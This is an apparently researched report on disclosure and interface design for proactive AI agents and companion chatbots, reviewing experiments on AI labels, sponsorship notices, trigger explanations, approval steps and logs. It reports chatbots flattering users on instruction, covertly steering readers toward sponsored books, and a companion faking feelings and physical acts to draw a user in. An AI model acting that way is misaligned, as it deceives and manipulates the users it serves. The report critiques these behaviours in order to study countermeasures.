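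Five Chinese government agencies issued measures on humanlike AI services on April 10, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The measures took effect on July 15. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* reports that earlier regulations concentrated on content, algorithms and data protection and gave little guidance on autonomous agents or services that imitate people. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) names users' emotional dependence and information security among the risks behind the measures. An identity disclosure might reduce emotional dependence, but neither risk has much to do with why a message arrived or who profits from it. Since the measures concern humanlike services, they probably cover an assistant that messages first only if it imitates a person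 closely enough.

### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

The Commission hopes that identity disclosures will help people avoid over-reliance and adjust their trust. The best direct test of this is *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 2,610 people were asked to discuss a real personal conflict, such as one over excluding someone, with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and morally acceptable.

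One group saw no banner. A second group saw a banner above the chat stating that the chatbot was AI and not human. The third group's banner added that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. The fourth group's banner also mentioned harm to people's relationships and well-being. The table gives each banner's effect (*d*) compared with no banner.

| Banner | Moral trust in the chatbot | Likelihood of using it again | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
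|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI, not human" | under 0.08 either way | under 0.08 either way | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Warning about agreement | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| Warning about agreement and harm | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on any measure. Both warnings slightly lowered trust and made the chatbot seem less objective, but they did not reliably change how participants judged their own behavior. They also did not change how much participants felt the chatbot understood and cared for them, which was the closest the study came to measuring mind perception.

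A small benefit is still possible. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect below 0.15 would be too small to matter, and the 95 percent confidence intervals for the two warnings included reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20 in participants' belief that they were right. The evidence against a benefit is stronger for willingness to repair the relationship, where the intervals for the plain banner and the warning about harm excluded an improvement of 0.15.

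Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, and the banners did not change that feeling. People may also accept that chatbots flatter users in general but doubt that it is happening to them. Or a warning might make users think they understand the system, which can lead them to rely on it more.

Identity disclosures have larger effects when people would otherwise assume that a human did the work. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organizations that disclosed using AI were trusted less because their work seemed less legitimate. Trust fell less among people who viewed AI favorably. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) adds that trust fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or required. In another study, readers rated identical texts far higher when they were labeled "Human" rather than "AI".

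The difference may be that an AI label was news to these readers but not to people who had just spent eight turns chatting with a chatbot. The tasks differed in many other ways, so this is only a likely explanation. If it is right, disclosing that an email came from a tenant's AI agent could change how the landlord sees the tenant but would barely change how the tenant sees the agent.

#### Repeated reminders

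Users of companion chatbots also usually know that they are talking to software. In an opinion paper from February 2026, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that compulsory reminders of this may therefore fail. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they think it would be a mistake to expect reminders to do much to protect people who knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation. They also warn that reminders could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated.

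The warning is an argument rather than an experimental result, so it is not evidence that the three-hour notices in New York or California have hurt anyone. Michigan State University (2026) reports that the two researchers want studies of the best wording for reminders and of how reminders affect emotional dependence. They accept that well-timed reminders can be useful in some contexts.

Disclosure is harder to time when a companion app writes first, perhaps at midnight, because the app rather than the user then determines when both the message and the notice appear. A reminder also might not change users' beliefs. In interviews by Feng and colleagues, some people knew that a program wakes their agent and still thought the agent decides for itself what to do.

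### Disclosing sponsorship and instructions

People say they want to know about commercial influence. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people, in which 56.3 percent expected advertising in chatbot answers within a year. Many worried that they would miss hidden ads because they trusted the AI. The sample was small, but the worry was reasonable, because few readers noticed the sponsored books in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues.

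That experiment is also the best test of whether disclosing an interest works. The warning and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce how often readers chose a sponsored book, but the standard errors that Salvi and colleagues report are consistent with anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The labels may therefore have had a moderate effect that the study was too small to confirm.

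The disclosure labels roughly doubled readers' score for identifying sponsored books. But when the researchers later revealed which books were sponsored, the share of readers who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell as much among those who had seen labels as among those who had not. Salvi and colleagues suspect that many readers saw the labels but did not consider them when judging whether the chatbot was biased.

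The labels may also have been in the wrong place. One of the chatbot's more successful tactics was to describe the other books briefly and flatly, which a label on a sponsored book doesn't reveal. It might have been more useful to disclose that the chatbot had instructions to make sponsored books sound better than the rest.

The notices that worked well in the study by Smith and colleagues described both the agent's motive and its methods, so it is unclear from the study which of the two helped. The agent's advice was also harmful, which gave people a reason to resist it. A reader who learns that a novel is sponsored may still want to read it, so an unchanged choice is weak evidence that the label failed.

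*LLMAdBench* (2026), a collection of human judgments about ads in chatbot answers, notes that few studies have examined disclosure systematically. It compares ads with and without a "Sponsored" label while keeping the content the same. This can show which ads people prefer, but an ad they prefer could still leave them mistaken about whom the chatbot serves.

#### What agent makers publish

Companies already disclose some information about their agents, such as OpenAI's rules for its models, Muse's record of its actions and OpenClaw's default prompts. Rules like OpenAI's describe what a company wants its models to do, but not what instructions a particular agent had when it recommended an airline. A record of actions can show that the agent compared four flights and offered the second cheapest without showing that an instruction favored that airline. OpenClaw's documentation covers only the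 project's defaults, so someone who uses a family member's installation would also need to see what the owner has added.

Companies have a commercial reason to keep disclosures brief. *Unspectacular Feed* describes a study in which detailed notices about a news organization's use of AI, including who was accountable for it, led readers to check sources more often. Such checking is useful to someone trying to find out whom an agent serves. But the notices also lowered readers' trust and reduced subscriptions, although readers had said they preferred detail.

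A company can also choose which true reason to give. In a study of AI-generated news images, readers responded better when the stated reason for using the images was to protect someone's privacy than when it was to save money. If a flight agent's message equally served an alert the user had set and the operator's sales target, the operator would presumably prefer to mention the alert.

### Whether anyone reads disclosures

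The European Commission partly agrees with the objection that people ignore the notices all of these rules require. It does not accept a disclosure that appears only in terms of use, because people often do not read them, and it warns that frequent notices can produce "banner blindness". It therefore considers one prominent notice before the first interaction enough in most cases, but expects reminders where the risks are greater, for example with companions, financial advice, or agents whose actions users need to keep under control.

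The Commission also wants agents to identify themselves to their own users at every new interaction. If each unprompted message counts as a new interaction, an agent that sends four messages a day will repeat the same notice about 1,460 times a year, and few people would still be reading it by the second month.

But inattention cannot explain everything. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, all three banners stayed in the same place for the whole conversation. The two that described the chatbot's behavior changed people's ratings, so at least some participants must have read them. The plain AI banner probably failed because it contained nothing new, and making it larger or showing it more often would not have fixed that.

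Good timing also makes a disclosure more effective, though still not reliable. In the study by Li and colleagues, more people noticed something wrong when an alert interrupted the work than when a general disclaimer appeared at the start, but most people in the interrupted group still noticed nothing.

Trigger and interest disclosures have an advantage over identity disclosures here because their content can change from message to message. "You set this alert in May" is useful on the day the alert goes off, and "this airline pays us" is useful when the user is about to accept. Nobody has tested whether people keep reading these disclosures after months of using a persistent agent.

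Users also need a reason to believe interest disclosures. Suppose a user thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the operator has a sales target, and then reads that the operator earns no commission on the flight. If operators without a target always include this line and operators with one include it 90 percent of the time, the chance of a sales target falls only to about 18 percent. If the threat of fines or lawsuits reduces that 90 percent to 10 percent, the chance falls to about 2 percent. An interest disclosure is therefore much more informative when someone can check it and penalize a false one.

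## Interface designs that show why an agent acted

An agent could explain why it acted ("I'm writing because the price alert you set in May went off") at the top of its message, behind a button, or in a log the user never opens. Designers also decide how the agent phrases its messages, who controls when it may send them, and whether it waits for approval. Each choice could change what users think the agent's goal is and whom it serves. Each also has a drawback, such as extra reading or misplaced trust.

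### Showing the trigger beside the message

The argument for showing the trigger comes from films of moving shapes, in which an object's change of course looked less intentional when a visible collision explained it. Similarly, a line such as "Price alert you set on May 14" would show the user an outside cause for the message, so they would have less reason to imagine that the agent had been thinking about their plans.

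*Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026) describes the closest test in software. The researchers built a browser assistant called SpotMe, which 16 people used while thinking aloud and exploring a public dashboard on fatal police use of force. Every 15 seconds, SpotMe sent a language model the last 30 seconds of screenshots, speech, and mouse and keyboard activity. The model chose whether to stay silent, offer help, or help at once. For instance, SpotMe could correct someone who misread 35 percent as 70. A log showed the evidence and reasoning behind each intervention and some decisions to stay silent.

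All 16 participants agreed that the explanations helped them understand why SpotMe intervened, with an average rating of 6.5 out of 7. But nobody used a version without explanations, and the researchers did not ask whether SpotMe seemed to have a mind, so the prediction from moving shapes is still an inference.

Some comments suggest instead that a reason written as deliberation could strengthen the impression of a mind. Before they saw the log, three participants had taken SpotMe's silences for lag or for waiting. Afterward, one of them called the silence "more of, like, a calculated decision", and another participant wanted to use the log to see "what it was thinking". The log had replaced a mechanical explanation with a mental one, though the new explanation was more accurate, since the model had selected silence. A line that names a price alert or a timer is less likely to give the impression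 of a mind.

Knowing what triggers an agent may not change how people describe it. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), 66 people solved sliding-block puzzles. A third had no help, a third could press a button to have an AI make some moves, and a third set a timer before each puzzle so that the AI took over after a period of inactivity, such as ten seconds. Although the people in the timer group had chosen the trigger themselves a few minutes earlier, one wrote that the AI "stepped in when I was stuck" and that it felt like "a gentle nudge". People can talk like this without believing that the program noticed anything, but the example shows how easily a timed action can seem tactful.

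The puzzle experiment also shows that a trigger line does not explain the choices an agent makes after it starts. The AI always calculated the shortest solution from the current position, but it gave no reasons for its moves. One participant felt that it "would choose incorrect moves on purpose", despite having a button to start the AI and knowing exactly why it had started. Another could not always tell whether it was helping. Similarly, a traveler who remembers setting a price alert may still wonder why the agent chose a particular airline.

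It is harder to show why a message seemed worth sending than to show what triggered it. Software can reliably record that an alert went off, but a language model has to write the explanation. Khan and colleagues describe SpotMe's log as an account for the user, not a trace of the model's internal reasoning. Five participants could see what SpotMe had picked up but still questioned its conclusion. "How would it know I'm confused?" one asked. Designers could at least visibly separate the model's explanation from the record of the alert, so that users don't trust the explanation as much as the record.

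### Letting users decide when an agent may act

An agent deciding whether to message a user has to guess how useful the message will be and how much it will disrupt them. Users could reduce this guesswork by setting limits in advance, but it is unclear whether they want to.

In *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution* (2016), Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues had 18 people prepare food trays with a two-armed robot that stood across the table. In one condition, the robot helped only when the person said, "Robot, can you help me?" In another, it helped when it detected a delay, and in the third, proactive condition, it helped whenever it could without getting in the way. Thirteen people ranked the proactive robot first, four chose the one that waited for a request, and one chose the one that responded to delays. On a separate question, 12 of the 18 preferred to let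 the robot take the initiative.

The paper's summary also states that people preferred having control, but they preferred it only to the robot that waited for a delay, which some participants called "lazy" or "hesitant". When people controlled the timing, they gave the robot about half the work, which is also what the proactive robot did unasked. They rated the two about equally, but spent more time idle and took longer to finish when they had to ask. Control therefore gained them little in this task, where everyone knew what the finished tray should look like and the robot had no reason to favor one bowl over another. People might want more control over an agent whose aims they have to guess.

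The timer in the puzzle experiment is a compromise, because the user sets the conditions and the software then acts without asking. People got about equally far with the timer and the button. Those with the timer rated the AI's helpfulness 5.0 out of 7, and those with the button rated it 4.1. This difference was statistically significant only after Luo and colleagues adjusted for how often people had received help or how far they had got. The results are weak evidence in favor of the timer and somewhat better evidence that it did no harm.

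#### Permission and private information

Control seems to matter more when an agent handles private information. In *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching*, Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2025) asked 200 people to watch four short videos of a coaching session and imagine being the client. Each session included an on-screen robot with access to the client's activity tracker and calendar. The videos varied in whether the robot first told the client what it had inferred, including that a "date night" might mean intimate activity, and whether it asked which items it could share with the human coach. They also varied in whether the robot later volunteered the information or waited for the coach to ask.

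| Explained its inferences | Asked permission | Volunteered information | Privacy rating (of 7) | Trust (of 7) | Lifelikeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 2.77 | 3.96 | 3.60 |
| Yes | No | No | 2.94 | 4.10 | 3.43 |
| No | Yes | No | 4.17 | 4.46 | 3.56 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4.75 | 4.81 | 3.89 |

The two robots that asked permission did better on privacy and trust. Explaining the inferences without offering a choice seems to have achieved little, perhaps because the client learned what the robot had inferred but could do nothing about it.

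The table is less informative about initiative because the researchers made only four of the eight possible videos. In those four, the robot volunteered information only when it had both explained and asked permission, or had done neither, so any effect of initiative cannot be separated from an effect of combining the other two features. The robots that volunteered information seemed more lifelike than the others by an average of 0.25 points, but so did the robots that asked permission, by 0.21.

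Participants also said whose robot they thought it was, which the videos left unclear. Ninety-seven thought it belonged to the coach, 86 to a third party, and only six to the client alone. People trusted the robot more when it asked permission, even though most believed it was someone else's. A travel agent that lets its user choose when to receive messages might gain trust in the same way, while still sending its sponsored offer at the chosen time.

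#### Watching without speaking

A single setting for how proactive an agent should be is probably too crude. At the end of their 90-minute sessions with SpotMe, seven of the 16 participants chose to let it help directly, four wanted it to ask first, two wanted it silent until they asked, and three said it depended on the situation. Nine left its access to the screen, speech and mouse fully on, but four of those nine still wanted it to ask first or stay silent until asked. Someone might similarly want an agent to keep tracking flight prices but mention them only on request.

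Showing people what an agent monitors can also give them extra work. One participant highlighted text "on purpose" for SpotMe, and another expected to have to click and scroll more deliberately if SpotMe could not hear her. Khan and colleagues call this "legibility work". With a persistent agent, this legibility work might include users arranging their calendars to suit the software.

All of these sessions lasted less than two hours, which is too short to show whether people tire of adjusting settings. *Agency Over Time* (Sarraf and Iden, 2026), from the information systems conference AMCIS, announces a four-week experiment in which an AI writing assistant generates suggestions for a business consulting task. Either the user or the system starts each interaction, and users have either a little or a lot of power to direct and configure the assistant. Sarraf and Iden predict that people will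 feel more in charge when they start the interaction, and will therefore value the suggestions more. They also predict that the power to steer will partly make up for what people lose when the system starts. The abstract gives no results. The outcomes it names are users' sense of control and their appreciation of the AI's work, so the experiment may not show what users think the assistant is trying to achieve.

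### Explanation on demand

When Yun and colleagues revealed their companion chatbot's hidden strategies after a month of conversations, some participants felt empowered and others disenchanted. The researchers therefore propose "translucent design", which lets users look at part of the system's workings when they want to, instead of showing everything to everyone. For example, a user who feels pushed could view the chatbot's current strategy and the memories it is using, then change either immediately. Twelve of the 22 participants wanted roughly this kind of control, such as a way to tell the chatbot to "stop digging so deep on days I'm tired".

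This would suit both the participant who wanted to see the plan to organize her replies and the one who feared that knowing it would spoil the conversation. But nobody in the study used a translucent version, so its benefits are untested. People also have to suspect something before they look for an explanation. Most readers in the sponsored book experiment noticed no bias, so they would have had no reason to press a button marked "Why this book?"

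Users would also still see little of the company behind the chatbot. Yun and colleagues call the provider an "invisible third actor" that can change the model or test a new version without warning, and users may attribute the resulting behavior to the chatbot "having an off day". A panel that lists strategies and memories would show that a chatbot is set to ask probing questions, but not that the company chose this setting because it keeps people talking, unless the company added that reason.

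Users who do open an explanation may become less careful. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants made decisions with advice from an AI. In one phase, they had a relevant piece of information, and the researchers told them that the AI lacked it. They agreed with the AI 77.3 percent of the time when they saw only its advice, 81.3 percent when they also saw brief reasoning, and 81.7 percent when the reasoning was long. Similarly, a neat explanation of why an earlier flight fits a user's calendar could make the user less likely to consider something only they know, such as that the host has cancelled the dinner.

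*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants often did not consider explanations in detail, especially when the AI's suggestion matched what they already thought. Users are therefore least likely to examine the explanation for an offer they already find attractive. In *ProactiveVA* (2025), users of a proactive data-analysis agent reported that its previews, notes on each step and self-explanations helped them understand it and made them trust the results more. Greater trust is an improvement only if the results are reliable, and these ratings do not show whether they are.

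### Neutral and personal wording

An agent's phrasing is most likely to mislead when it gives a feeling or a private life as the reason for a message. For example, "I was thinking of you" is a claim about what triggered the message, and it is false for an agent that does nothing between runs. "I found a cheaper flight" also uses the first person, but it describes something the software did.

The companion in the study by Yun and colleagues used many such phrases. It announced that it was bored before changing the subject and claimed to have just made coffee. Five of the 22 participants objected to its accounts of physical actions. One wished it had admitted that it could not eat lunch, because the pretense, meant to draw her in, "had the opposite effect". Claims about feelings had more influence. Another participant changed how she behaved when the chatbot "expressed feelings", and thought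 at one point, "I just hurt this AI's feelings, I need to make up for it." A notice that read "Changing the subject, because this chatbot is set to cover many topics" would have shown her the real cause and given her no reason to apologize.

Every version of the chatbot posed as a human and remembered past conversations, so this was not a controlled comparison. The experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues was better controlled, but the chatbot that seemed most humanlike also had a human name and varied its reply speed, so its wording may not be why it seemed humanlike. Neither study compared "I was thinking of you" with a plain notice as the opening of the same unprompted message. The studies give some reason to think that personal wording affects how people treat an agent, but much less that people would learn from neutral wording whom the agent serves.

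Neutral wording can hide things too. "Earlier flight recommended" makes no false claim to friendship, but it also conceals who is recommending the flight.

### Approval steps and action logs

dots, Muse and Spark all ask for approval before certain actions. Jung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an AI Act?*, argue that users should be able to defer or modify a suggested action as well as reject it. Their model is conceptual and untested, but the distinction is useful. A traveler who can only accept or refuse an earlier flight may accept it when they would have preferred the same flight on another airline.

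People do not want to approve everything. One SpotMe participant thought answering a question before every bit of help would become "tedious and annoying", and preferred to let it help and ignore what he didn't need. The students who tried OpenClaw felt differently about an email to a professor, which they could not take back. Approval steps are therefore most useful for purchases and messages to other people. If they appear too often, users may start pressing "yes" without reading, and the steps would then record consent but provide little protection.

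Most evidence on logs concerns how hard they are to use. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), participants who stayed to watch an agent's reasoning struggled to pick out its key decisions. *Useful but Unwieldy* (2026) describes coding agents' reasoning messages as text-heavy, particularly during planning. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026) argues that ChatGPT's agent mode shows too many steps for users to review, which could make them less inclined to supervise it. These findings don't show what share of users open a log a week after the event, but they suggest that a complete audit trail like Muse's would be more useful to an investigator than to most owners.

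A shorter record might help. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* presents a tool called Sidecar, which reads the agent's reasoning and displays cards showing choices the user's request left open, such as which formula to use. A card for an AI travel agent might read, "You didn't name an airline. The agent chose one." The card would point the user to the decision that a commission could have influenced, though it would not mention a commission.

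### The rebooking message in three versions

Suppose the flight agent's original message is "I was thinking about your Friday and found you a better flight! Shall I switch you?" The table shows how three of these designs might change it. All the details are invented.

| Design | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Trigger shown, neutral wording | "Price alert you set on May 14, to be home for Friday's dinner: the 2:10 p.m. flight now costs $40 less than your 6:30 p.m. booking." |
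| Explanation on demand | The same notice with a button, "Why this flight?", which opens: "Compared four flights on two airlines. Used your alert and calendar. Operator's instruction: list partner airlines first." |
| Approval with open choices | "Nothing is booked yet. You didn't name an airline, so the agent chose one. Rebooking costs $25 and can't be undone." Buttons: "Rebook", "See other airlines", "Not now", "Stop this alert". |

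The first version may remind the user that the dinner is off, but it could also satisfy them before they wonder about the airline. The second shows the operator's instruction if the operator includes it and the user presses the button. The third shows that the real saving is $15. It doesn't mention the instruction, but the user can get around the instruction by looking at other airlines.

A message combining all three would be too long for most people to finish reading on a phone. A reasonable compromise would be to put the trigger in every message and keep the longer approval step for actions that cost money or can't be undone. The operator's instruction would be more useful in the approval step than behind a button, because the user has to decide there.

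### Whether plainer agents would be less useful

One objection to these designs is that people like agents that behave more like companions and less like forms. The chatbot in *ComPeer* (2024) offers peer support and messages users first, basing the timing and content on earlier conversations. Luo and colleagues report that it improved stress management and satisfied users more than a chatbot that only answered. *Position* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2026) makes a more general case for initiative, arguing that people often don't know what to ask for.

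However, both are arguments for initiative, and an agent can send the first message in plain language and state what triggered it. Kaur and colleagues also want limits on initiative. They borrow a model from workplace research in which employees have core duties with strict rules, a surrounding area where initiative is welcome because mistakes can be corrected, and an outer boundary past which initiative becomes overreach. Telling someone about a cheaper flight falls within the middle area, while buying a nonrefundable ticket without being asked probably falls outside it.

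The objection is stronger against neutral wording. People sent more messages to the humanlike chatbot in the experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, so a company that switched to plain notices might lose some conversation. Whether its users would lose anything depends on the product. Of the 22 people who solved the sliding-block puzzles without help, 17 said they would want an AI to be a tool, and one wanted to avoid the "distraction of being a teammate". Someone rebooking a flight probably feels much the same. People who use a companion for company want warmth, and a notice that begins "Scheduled message, 8:00 a.m." would remove much of it. An explanation they can open when they choose would suit them better, along with a companion that asks about their morning without claiming to have made coffee.
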